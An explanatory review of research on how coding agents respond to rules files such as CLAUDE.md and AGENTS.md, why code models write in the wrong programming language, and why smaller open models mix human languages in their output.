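Most published advice favors short files. Anthropic's documentation recommends fewer than 200 lines and warns that longer files "reduce adherence". McMillan cites HumanLayer's *Writing a good CLAUDE.md* for a limit of about 300 lines. According to that guide, Claude is more likely to ignore a file's instructions if much of the file is irrelevant to the task.

McMillan found no evidence that length alone reduces adherence in files of up to 500 lines, and his 25-line file had the lowest adherence rate. But he lengthened the files by adding text around a single rule, and he checked only that rule. Real files usually get longer because people add rules, which makes a model much less likely to follow all of them.

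Eliav's essay experiment shows how large. Scripts checked rules such as required words, forbidden words and the number of paragraphs. These are the shares of essays that followed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

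Compounding alone would not produce such a steep fall. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, it would have satisfied all 40 about 77% of the time (0.938⁴). Fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is probably hard in itself, so the numbers may not carry over to code. But Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern with agents' instructions. Models almost never followed all the rules once the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. The longer instructions may also have contained more rules, so this result can't separate the effect of length from that of the number of rules.

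Long files are also harder to keep up to date. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how a team at OpenAI used the company's Codex agent to build a product of about a million lines. The team started with one big AGENTS.md file, which filled up with outdated rules and crowded out the task. They replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to more detailed documents elsewhere in the project. The article does not measure adherence, but Xu and Wu's results make the concern about outdated rules more serious, because the agents in their study followed old rules nine times out of ten.

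Anthropic has also shortened its own instructions, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models without a measurable loss on its coding tests (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026). It replaced strict rules, such as a default of writing no comments, with a request to match the surrounding code. This suggests that the newer models did not need most of the old text to write good code. It does not show that they follow the remaining rules more often, because Anthropic did not report results for adherence.

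The advice on layout has less support. Anthropic recommends headings and bullet points, which it says Claude follows more easily than dense paragraphs. In Eliav's experiment, the two Claude models followed rules about as well in prose as in a plain list, with differences of less than one percentage point at 40 and 80 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception. With 40 rules, its compliance was 18 percentage points lower when they were in prose, often because it returned fragments of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

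## Do written rules make the resulting code better or worse?

On average, rules files make little difference to whether an agent's code passes its tests. The broadest comparison so far found no significant change in success rates, while costs rose by about a fifth. A single rule can still do a lot of damage, and tests usually can't detect the improvements developers want from style rules.

### Rules in a single request

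Rules about the form of code can stop it from working. In *SWE-IF*, adding five such rules to a request lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by an average of about 6% across 31 models. This drop is relative, so a model that solved 50% of the problems without the rules would solve about 47% with them.

The effect of adding rules varied widely between models. Kimi K2's success on contest problems fell from 63.6% to 53.2%. Claude Opus 4 solved slightly more practical tasks with five rules (52.1%) than with none (51.1%), despite the paper's statement that success fell for every model.

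Introducing the rules one at a time, as edits to existing code, raised the share of outputs that followed every rule but often broke more code. On practical tasks, the average loss in correctness grew from 5.8% to 9.3%, but on contest problems, five of the seven leading models had smaller losses with this method. A developer who asks for style changes after getting working code has reason to rerun the tests.

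### Do random rules help as much as expert ones?

For *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 rules files from GitHub, containing 25,532 usable rules. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. A fix counts as a success if it passes the project's tests.

The team first attempted all 500 tasks three times without rules. It kept the 58 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice, because rules have little room to matter on tasks that an agent always or never solves. It then ran those 58 tasks once with each kind of rules file:

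| Rules file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Expert-written rules | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Original CLAUDE.md files only | 56.9% |

Random and expert rules each raised success by 13.8 percentage points, or eight tasks. This gain looks larger than it would in ordinary use because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks on which, they report, rules made no difference. If they are right, eight extra successes would raise the score on the full benchmark by only 1.6 points.

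They suggest that instructions prime the model to work more carefully, regardless of their content. But developers had written the random files for real projects, so those files may have included generally useful advice, such as running the tests. The shuffled files also kept each sentence intact. A file of similar length with no rules in it would be a better test of priming.

A simpler explanation is that the run without rules scored low by chance. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved an average of 60.3% across three runs without rules. The seven kinds of rules file in the table average 59.6%. Compared with the 60.3% baseline, random and expert rules gain only 3.5 points, and four of the seven kinds do worse than no file.

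Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the baselines but still conclude that rules help. None of the seven differences is statistically significant alone, so they rely on all seven being positive. If each had an even chance of being positive, the probability that all seven would be is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but all seven use the same baseline, and one unlucky baseline run would make every kind of file look helpful. Random rules may have matched expert rules because neither had much effect.

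### Prohibitions and positive instructions

The study also tried to identify which rules help. Starting with 18 expert rules, the team removed one at a time and ran the agent on 35 tasks. Seven rules changed the success rate by more than five points:

| Rule | Effect of including it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | +20.0 |
| Do not install new dependencies | +8.6 |
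| Do not modify unrelated files | +5.7 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | −8.6 |
| Handle edge cases | −11.4 |
| Follow the existing code style | −14.3 |
| Read the existing test files | −14.3 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the helpful rules were all prohibitions, while the harmful ones all told the agent to do something. They therefore advise developers to tell agents what not to do. They argue that a capable agent can already write code, so extra instructions mostly distract it.

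The evidence for this advice is weak. The 20-point effect amounts to seven tasks. It is the only effect that is significant on its own, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The overall pattern is significant if only effects above five points count (p = 0.029), but not if the cut-off is ten points (p = 0.25) or if the test uses all 18 effects without a cut-off (p ≈ 0.13).

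Other results in the paper suggest the opposite. When the team applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent could usually solve, the ban on new dependencies was among the three worst rules, with four failures. The agent failed two of those tasks even without a rule. With all 18 rules, the agent solved fewer of the 35 tasks (65.7%) than in any of the five runs without rules (68.6% to 74.3%).

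Even if the pattern is real, grammatical form may not cause it. All three helpful prohibitions limit how much the agent changes, which suits a benchmark of bug fixes. A fair test would phrase the same rule as both a prohibition and a positive instruction, as Tsuchida and colleagues did when they measured compliance.

Zhang and colleagues recorded only whether each fix passed its tests, not whether the agent followed its instructions. We therefore can't tell whether "follow the existing code style" distracted the agent, or whether the agent ignored it and the difference was chance. The tests also don't measure whether the rule made the style more consistent, which is the reason to include it.

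### No file, a generated file or a developer's file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used more models and less selective tasks. Its new benchmark contains 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written a rules file. Each agent attempted each task without a file, with a file it had generated itself, and with the developers' file.

| Model | Success: no file | Generated | Developers' | Cost per task: no file | Generated | Developers' |
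|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Files written by developers raised success by 2.4 percentage points on average, and generated files lowered it by about 2. Neither change was statistically significant. The gain from developers' files was 13 more successes in 552 attempts, 11 of them by Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model. The difference between the two kinds of file was significant (p = 0.038). The paper reports this difference as 7%, a relative figure equal to about four percentage points.

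The increase in cost is clearer, averaging 23% for generated files and 19% for developers' files. (The paper calls 19% the maximum, but its own table shows an increase of about 42% for GPT-5.2.) On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of real bug reports, generated files raised costs by 20% and again did not improve the success rate.

Unlike *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, this study checked whether agents acted on the files, and found that they mostly did. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. When the team removed the testing section from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on the new benchmark and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

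Much of the information in the files may be available elsewhere in the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation and reran three of the agents, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. The team recommends leaving out generated files for now and using hand-written ones only for information missing from the project's ordinary documentation, such as unusual conventions.

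### The case for rules files

Some developers interpret the same data more favorably. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who argues that the study is "actually vouching for good AGENTS.md files", since the hand-written files did better than the generated ones. That difference is a fair reason to write a file by hand instead of generating it, but it doesn't show that a hand-written file is better than none.

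In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in speed. They had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds (28.6%), and the model's median text output fell by 16.6%. But the median total of text read and written barely changed, and the team did not test whether the code was correct.

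*Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format and promotes its use. GitHub's Copilot agent did two tasks in one project, with and without a twelve-line AGENTS.md file. In a first trial with one run per condition, the file seemed to make the agent 44% slower and 41% more expensive on the harder task. With five runs per condition, however, the file reduced median time by 27% and median cost by 24% on a loosely specified task, and reduced both by 9 to 10% on the harder one.

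Griffiths attributes part of the gain to an instruction to keep changes within the scope of the task, which led to 26% smaller changes on the loosely specified task. On the harder task, two of the five runs without the file wasted time exploring the project again or building a release version nobody had requested, while none of the runs with the file did either.

Repeating the runs was a clear improvement, but a single run can mislead by 44%, so with only five runs the 9 to 10% gain could easily be noise. The post also gives no test results, so it can't show that the file made the code more correct. In another post, the Agentic AI Foundation itself calls the experiment "useful evidence rather than a general benchmark".

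Augment Code, a company that makes a coding agent, reports much larger effects in both directions. Zhenylenko (2026), in *A good AGENTS.md is a model upgrade*, tested dozens of AGENTS.md files from the company's own codebase. The best improved the code as much as switching from Anthropic's small Haiku model to its larger Opus model, while the worst led to worse code than having no file. If individual files differ that much, an average effect near zero could hide many files that help and many that harm.

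### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Lulla and colleagues measured speed, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured success and cost, so their findings on time and correctness could both be right. They do seem to conflict on effort, because closely related models running in Codex produced less text with a file in the Lulla study but cost more with one in the Gloaguen study. Lulla and colleagues used only small changes and chose files that describe the project's structure and conventions. Either choice could explain the difference, but nobody has tested them separately.

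Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, offers another explanation. A context file can change the outcome only on tasks of borderline difficulty, and those tasks differ between agents. Of 15 tasks that both Claude Code and Codex attempted, six were borderline for only one of them. This could help explain why studies of correctness disagree, but it doesn't explain the conflict Khatri wanted to resolve, because Lulla and colleagues did not measure correctness.

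Khatri's experiment found that the rules file had almost no effect on success. With the full file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. But the experiment was small, with 288 runs on at most 17 tasks. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

Khatri examined the failed runs that had come close to passing and found that the agents lacked skill rather than information about the project. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code retried only after a request had failed, a mistake that a general description of the project would not have fixed.

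A rules file can still save work without changing the result. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This evidence comes from only a handful of tasks, but it fits the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which suggests considering short, specific commands that prevent failed attempts and not assuming that a rules file helps by default.

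Newer models may also make old rules unnecessary. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) recreated past mistakes by agents in a personal project, with and without the fixes added to prevent them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the mistake did not return even without its fix. Most of the fixes were automatic checks, so this is only weak evidence about written rules.

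### Obeying a rule too strictly

Following a rule can also break an agent's code. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word rules file and ran hidden tests on their code. The code passed 98.2% of the tests without the file, 90.9% with it, and 97.0% with a neutral file of about the same length.

Nearly all of the loss came from Codex CLI running GPT-6.1 Sol, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry. The key is a code sent with a request so that the server can recognize a repeat and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The rule's example was payments, but Codex applied it to other operations too. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the program rejected their requests.

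Codex's interpretation was defensible because the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of an unclear requirement. But the file also told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the other three agents, which gave priority to the task, lost less than 2.5 points each. Codex passed every test with the neutral file, so the content of the rules mattered here, not just the presence of a file. The tests followed Dhuri's reading of the tasks, and another tester might have accepted the extra requirement.

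### Qualities that tests miss

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures code quality more directly than a test suite can, by having agents extend their own code over several rounds. Better prompts reduced the code's initial verbosity by up to 34.8% and a measure of poor structure by up to 62.3%, but the code still got worse in later rounds.

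## Why do models sometimes write in the wrong programming language?

Suppose a user gives CodeLlama-13B the beginning of a Java class. A comment specifies a Java function that finds the last two digits of a factorial, and the prompt ends with `public Integer lastTwoDigits(Integer n) {`, so the model only has to write the body. Instead, it writes a complete Python function, `get_last_two_digits_of_factorial`, which returns a string rather than the integer required by the Java signature. It also adds three tests, two of which are wrong. One gives the last two digits of 10! as "4", but 10! is 3,628,800, so they are "00".

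This example comes from *Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025), which uses that term for code written in a programming language other than the one requested. The problem is common in small open-weight models when the prompt only implies the language, and much rarer when the prompt names it. Models mostly switch to Python or to a language similar to the requested one. The version of CodeLlama in the example was also quantized, meaning its parameters were stored at lower numerical precision so that it could run on cheaper hardware. Quantization can make the problem considerably worse.

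### Identifying the language

Moumoula and colleagues tested ten models on about 75,000 samples covering 16 programming languages. Eight are open-weight models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini. The models always output the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain why they used the wrong language.

Four programs classified each answer by programming language. If they disagreed, a decision procedure gave the most weight to the most accurate program and also used typical features of each language. The combined method was right 98.2% of the time on a validation sample. An error rate of nearly 2% makes little difference for a model that writes a quarter of its answers in the wrong language, but it could explain much of the language confusion reported for the best models.

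Some detected confusion may also be harmless. Nearly all JavaScript is valid TypeScript, which adds type annotations to JavaScript. A model that leaves out the annotations may still have satisfied a request for TypeScript, but the detector could label its code as JavaScript.

The team then ran each answer through Tree-sitter, a library that builds a syntax tree and reports errors. This check used the detected language instead of the requested one, so a Python answer to a Java request passes if it is well-formed Python.

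### How often it happens

The main results come from three sets of problems converted with BabelCode, a framework that turns a Python benchmark into versions for other languages. Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*. The model typically sees a task description and the opening of a function in the target language, as in the Java example.

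The table compares these results with two tests whose prompts named the programming language. In HumanEval-XL, models write new programs from instructions in one of 23 human languages. In the translation test, based on the McEval benchmark, models convert existing code into another programming language. Each percentage is the share of answers in the right programming language, except in the third column, which gives the most common wrong language and its share of the wrong answers.

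| Model | BabelCode | Most common wrong language (BabelCode) | HumanEval-XL | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.6% | Java (64%) | >99.9% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 96.6% | Python (50%) | >99.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.1% | Java (45%) | >99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.7% | Java (58%) | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.1% | JavaScript (46%) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 87.1% | Python (77%) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
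| CodeLlama-13B | 87.0% | Java (37%) | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 86.0% | Python (50%) | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5% | Python (37%) | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 74.3% | Python (67%) | 93.1% | 98.2% |

Extra training on code does not seem to help. StarCoder2, a model built for programming, did worst on BabelCode, while the general-purpose Mistral-7B beat five larger models. Comparing related models is fairer, and in both available pairs the scores differed by only one percentage point. Qwen2.5-Coder did worse than Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did better than DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The large gaps are between model families.

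### Python, Java and other destinations

Python is the most common wrong language overall, and Moumoula and colleagues call it the "universal attractor". In their table, though, it ranks first for only five of the ten models. Java ranks first for four others, and JavaScript for Mistral-7B. Python leads overall because the models that drift towards it include those that make the most mistakes. StarCoder2, for example, wrote Python instead of the requested language in about 17% of all its BabelCode answers.

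The drift to Java looks more like confusion between similar languages. The paper's diagrams show models answering C# and C++ requests in Java, and PHP and TypeScript requests in JavaScript. About 3.6% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were in Java by mistake. Requests for C# make up 6–8% of the test, so they could account for all of these mistakes. Answers to requests for Lua, Kotlin and Scala were spread across many languages.

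Code in the wrong language parsed without errors 93–99% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96–99.8% for code in the right language. It is probably well formed because each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the first few largely determine the language. Once a model has written `def`, Python becomes by far the most likely continuation, even if the prompt was in Java. A small advantage for Python at the start could therefore decide the language of the whole program.

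Moumoula and colleagues go further and suggest that models switch to languages in which they can write more valid code, but their results don't show this. For every model, code in the wrong language parsed slightly less often than code in the right one. Testing the claim would require comparing the wrong-language code with code in the requested language for the same tasks, which the models did not write.

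The wrong-language programs also work less often. For StarCoder2, 39–76% of programs in the right language ran and passed at least one test, depending on the problem set, compared with 21–63% of those in the wrong language. Part of this gap may arise because models tend to use the wrong language on harder tasks. Even when a Python function passes its tests, a developer whose project needs Java can rarely use it.

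### Did the prompts name the language?

These rates measure disobedience only if the prompts made the target language clear. In one part of the study, the team deliberately named no language when it gave the models 880 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. It counted Python as correct. Nine models wrote Python at least 97% of the time. Mistral-7B did so for 67% of the problems and mostly chose C++ for the rest. C++ is an acceptable answer to a request that names no language, so these figures show which language each model defaults to.

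A model can default strongly to one language and still usually follow requests for another. StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder both wrote Python for every LiveCodeBench problem, but on BabelCode, StarCoder2 used the right language 74% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder 97%.

The BabelCode prompts are harder to classify. The paper says they gave explicit instructions, but it also attributes the much better HumanEval-XL results to explicit language names and concludes that confusion is pervasive "without explicit cues".

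BabelCode's design probably explains the inconsistency. According to Orlanski and colleagues, the framework replaces each mention of "Python" in the original task with the name of the target language. If a task reads only "write a function," there is no name to replace, and the model has to recognize the language from the signature and the comment format.

In their own experiments, Orlanski and colleagues added a template that named the language twice, once by calling the model an expert in it and once above the space for the solution. The Java example in *Programming Language Confusion* lacks this template. The example looks like the text in the dataset's field for the signature and its comment, which gabeorlanski's *Dataset Card for BabelCode MBPP* describes. Moumoula and colleagues also added a short instruction asking for a complete solution. Unless that instruction named the language,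 the BabelCode results probably mix prompts that stated the language with prompts that only implied it.

For some pairs of languages, the implied version is a weak hint. One of the C# prompts that Orlanski and colleagues print begins with `class Solution {`, just as the Java example does. Its last line appears below, followed by what the same line would look like in Java:

```
public int GetStringLength(string s) {
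public Integer getStringLength(String s) {
```

A C# programmer would recognize the difference from Java at once, but it consists only of two capital letters and the name of a type. If no other cue separates the two languages, a model that continues in Java has missed a subtle cue, which is a less serious failure than ignoring the words "in C#". Haskell or Lua prompts should be much harder to mistake for Python.

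### What naming the language does

When prompts named the language, seven of the ten models wrote in it more than 99% of the time on HumanEval-XL. BabelCode also includes a version of the HumanEval problems, so we can compare the two benchmarks fairly closely. With English instructions, Llama-3.1-8B used the correct language 67.8% of the time on BabelCode's version and 99.9% of the time on HumanEval-XL. For StarCoder2, the rates were 71.6% and 95.5%.

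Even so, the two benchmarks differ in more than whether the prompt names the language. HumanEval-XL covers 12 programming languages, so it may leave out some of the harder ones, and its prompts have a different format. A direct test would add the language's name to the BabelCode prompts and change nothing else. The improvement is large enough that naming the language very probably causes much of it, but we can't tell exactly how much.

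The human language of the instructions made little difference. StarCoder2 did 2.6 percentage points worse when the instructions were not in English, and the other models changed by less than half a point.

When translating code between programming languages, every model wrote in the requested language more than 98% of the time. Moumoula and colleagues suggest that processing code in the source language helps keep the model writing in the target language. The simpler explanation is that a translation request has to name the target language. This fits the earlier finding that models do best on rules that a single name or keyword can express.

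### Quantization

Moumoula and colleagues repeated the tests on quantized versions of four models. Quantized models often store each parameter in about four or five bits instead of sixteen. The table shows the share of answers in the right language before and after quantization.

| Model | BabelCode | HumanEval-XL | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 74.3% → 51.9% | 93.1% → 68.9% | 98.2% → 98.1% |
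| CodeLlama-13B | 87.0% → 73.6% | 96.0% → 84.2% | 99.0% → 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5% → 65.1% | 99.5% → 98.7% | 99.2% → 99.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.1% → 86.1% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 99.5% → 99.7% |

StarCoder2's result on HumanEval-XL is the study's clearest example of a model failing to follow an instruction. The prompts named the language, but the quantized model used a different one almost a third of the time, and 95% of those answers were in Python.

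The paper's own table contradicts its conclusion that quantization increases confusion in every task. Translation rates barely changed, and two of the four models improved slightly. On BabelCode, the confusion became more concentrated in one language for three of the models, not more scattered as the paper reports. Python's share of the wrong answers rose from 37% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 87% for StarCoder2. CodeLlama's most common wrong language changed from Java, at 37%, to Python, at 71%. Only Mistral-7B's confusion became more scattered.

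Lower precision may not be the only cause. The quantized models came from Ollama, a program for running models locally, which may format prompts differently. Mistral-7B's result on LiveCodeBench suggests that something else changed. The prompts named no language, and the full model wrote Python for 67% of the problems, while the quantized model did so for 99.9%. That shift is surprisingly large for a loss of precision alone, and it goes in the opposite direction to the drop the paper describes.

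Whatever the cause, the published results for the full model may be much better than those of the version a user downloads from Ollama.

### Where the preference for Python comes from

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) examined which programming language a model chooses when the task doesn't specify one. The study gave eight models tasks from six benchmarks, excluding any that mentioned a programming language, and collected three answers to each. Depending on the model, 90–97% of the tasks got at least one answer in Python.

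Python is a sensible choice for many short exercises, so the team also asked for the initial code for five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Each of the eight models answered each request 100 times. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). Seven models chose it most often for the trading platform. None of the 4,000 answers used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

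When the team asked the same models to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations, so ignorance is unlikely to explain most of these choices. Python might still be reasonable for a quick first draft, and the prompts did not specify whether the user wanted one.

A model's default language also varies. The reference solutions in the AixBench benchmark are in Java, but its task descriptions named no language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54% of the tasks and Python for 39%, so something in the wording evidently led it to choose Java.

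Models have similar habits with libraries. They used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The prompts told them to use some external library, which may have encouraged this, but Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they varied that instruction. The models used pandas, a well-established library for handling data tables, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative. An explicit rule can overcome such a habit, as it did when Hanzhang Tang banned Python's standard logging library.

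Models favor Python partly because they see a great deal of it in training, but the amount of public code doesn't fully explain the preference. In the collection of public code that Orlanski and colleagues assembled, Java made up 37% and Python 17%. Twist and colleagues point out that Python only recently became the leading language on GitHub. They suspect that model developers include extra Python when they choose training data, or favor it in the later training that teaches a model to answer requests. Many standard coding tests are also in Python, which would encourage this. Companies rarely publish the details of their training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

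The mix of training data affects how well models write each language. When Orlanski and colleagues trained small models on a more balanced mix, success in the rarer languages rose by 66% in relative terms, while success in the common ones fell by 13%. Balanced data might also make models less likely to use the wrong language, but that needs a separate test because the study measured whether programs worked, not whether they were in the requested language.

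Models probably mix up similar languages because they learn them partly together. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that languages with similar syntax benefit from joint training, since a model can reuse patterns from one in the other. Interference was limited, although models got slightly worse at Python when it was mixed with other languages. Shared patterns could also make it easier for a model to slip from C# into Java, but the paper measured how well models learn, not which language they write in.

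None of this research directly observes the moment when a model picks the wrong language. Moumoula and colleagues looked only at finished programs, not at the token probabilities behind them. A useful next step would be to compare the probabilities the model assigns to `def` and to a valid Java token at the start of its answer, with and without the word "Java" in the prompt.

### Two languages in one file

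A model can also mix languages within a single program. Moumoula and colleagues saw lines and blocks that combined the syntax of several languages, but could not count these cases because their detection tools assign one language to each program. Some of them probably show up as parsing errors.

Two studies from 2026 provide examples from TLA+, a language for describing precisely how a system should behave. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models, mainly from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, to describe programs in TLA+. In one case, a model joined two pieces of text with `+`, as in Python, instead of the `\o` that TLA+ requires, so the file did not compile. In another, a model selected a character from a piece of text by its position, which works in Python but not in TLA+, and the error appeared only when the description ran.

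*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports that illegal symbols, many of them from other languages, caused fewer than 10% of the failures that the TLA+ parser detected. A wider scan of the files found contamination rates of 7.5% and 12.6% under two ways of prompting. Some of this contamination was stray backticks from Markdown, which is a text format and not a programming language, so these rates overstate how often models mix programming languages. TLA+ is also rare in public code, and the problem may be less frequent in more common languages.

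Models sometimes use the right syntax but follow the conventions of another language. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) found that models translating code into Go often kept variables that the new program no longer needed. Many languages allow this, but a Go program with unused variables won't compile.

These errors stop the program, but *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) describes a less visible kind, in which a model uses an operator or function as if it worked the way it does in another language. For example, `-7 % 3` is 2 in Python but −1 in Java. If a model writes Java that relies on Python's result, the code can compile and look correct but give wrong answers for negative numbers. A language detector would not flag this code, and a test would catch the error only if it included a negative number.

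### Preventing it

The best-supported remedy is to name the language in the prompt, even if the surrounding code makes it obvious. Moumoula and colleagues also recommend including typical opening code, a function definition and a tag that labels the code block with its language, though they did not test these cues separately. BabelCode's prompts already contained function openings in the target language, and StarCoder2 still got a quarter of its answers wrong, so such cues are not enough for every model.

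A program written entirely in the wrong language is also easy to catch if the check uses the requested language. A Java compiler will reject a Python function, whereas a tool that first detects the language and then looks for errors may accept it. Compilation is less useful for telling apart closely related languages, such as JavaScript and TypeScript.

The newest model in *Programming Language Confusion* is GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025, which wrote in the right language more than 99.9% of the time on HumanEval-XL. There appears to be no comparable test of models released in 2026, but current leading models probably make this mistake very rarely when a prompt names the language. Their default choices may change more slowly. Twist and colleagues expect the preference for Python to persist unless developers change how they train and evaluate models. They also cite early evidence that coding agents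 working in existing projects choose a wider range of libraries, perhaps because the project's own code guides them.

The risk is greatest for people who run small models on their own hardware. They should test the exact version they plan to use, after quantization, in every programming language they need.

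## Why do smaller open models mix human languages in code and explanations?

Open-weight models sometimes put Chinese characters into a comment, string or explanation that should be in English or some other language. Researchers call unintended text in the wrong human language "language confusion". It is rare, affecting 0.12% to 1.5% of responses in a test on programming problems, depending on the model. The immediate cause is that a token from the wrong language sometimes gets the highest score, although a correct token usually ranks close behind. Small models are often worse, but the model family and the later stages of training seem to matter at least as much as size.

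### Stray text and legitimate mixing

These two comments mean the same thing:

```python
# Skip the 空行 before parsing
# 解析前跳过空行
```

The first has the Chinese for "blank lines" in an English sentence, which nobody would want. The second is entirely in Chinese, which a Chinese-speaking team might well ask for, but the Python keywords around it would still be in English. A filter that restricted the model to a single script would therefore stop a Chinese speaker from getting working code. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, count comments like the second as legitimate mixing, along with technical terms such as ReLU and lessons that explain foreign phrases.

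Users have reported the problem with recent Chinese models. On MiniMax's website, Cardona writes that the company's 2.5 model very commonly mixes Chinese characters into Spanish output, in both Cursor and Claude Code. Jeanchallet, in *chinese characters show up in french output*, quotes a French answer from GLM-4.7 that contained "荐告ique" and "S茅par茅s".

The second of these words should be "séparés", and the error in it probably has a different cause. The usual text encoding, UTF-8, stores é as two bytes, and an older Chinese encoding, GBK, reads them as 茅. Either some software decoded the text wrongly or the model had learned from text with this error. This doesn't explain the first word. Jeanchallet tried to reproduce the mixture and couldn't, which is unsurprising if it is rare and partly random.

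### The first benchmark

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) created the first standard test for this problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, with 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. They distinguished between answers entirely in the wrong language and answers with only some lines or words in the wrong language. When users wrote in the language they wanted, Llama 3 70B kept every line in that language in only 46% of its answers, mostly because it tended to reply in English. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both reached 99%. Llama 3.1 70B is the same size as Llama 3 70B, so its developer must have fixed most of the problem through training.

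When prompts in English asked for an answer in another language, Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell to 81% and GPT-4o's to 92%. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models mix languages in code, because the team removed prompts that required code.

### How a wrong-language token wins

In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, had Qwen3-8B translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Korean. They used only sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters. They then examined the steps at which the tokens the model might pick included one from the wrong language. The wrong-language token ranked first at 57% of these confusion points, but a token from the right language was in the top three at 99% of them.

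Always picking the top token would therefore go wrong at more than half of these points. But the model nearly always has a usable alternative, so blocking wrong-language tokens could fix most errors without retraining.

Part of the reason for the wrong ranking lies in how the model scores tokens. At each step, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. Every token *i* in its vocabulary also has a list of numbers, its output embedding, *eᵢ*. The token's score is the dot product of the two, which depends on their lengths, or norms, and on the angle *θᵢ* between them:

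scoreᵢ = h · eᵢ = ‖h‖ · ‖eᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ

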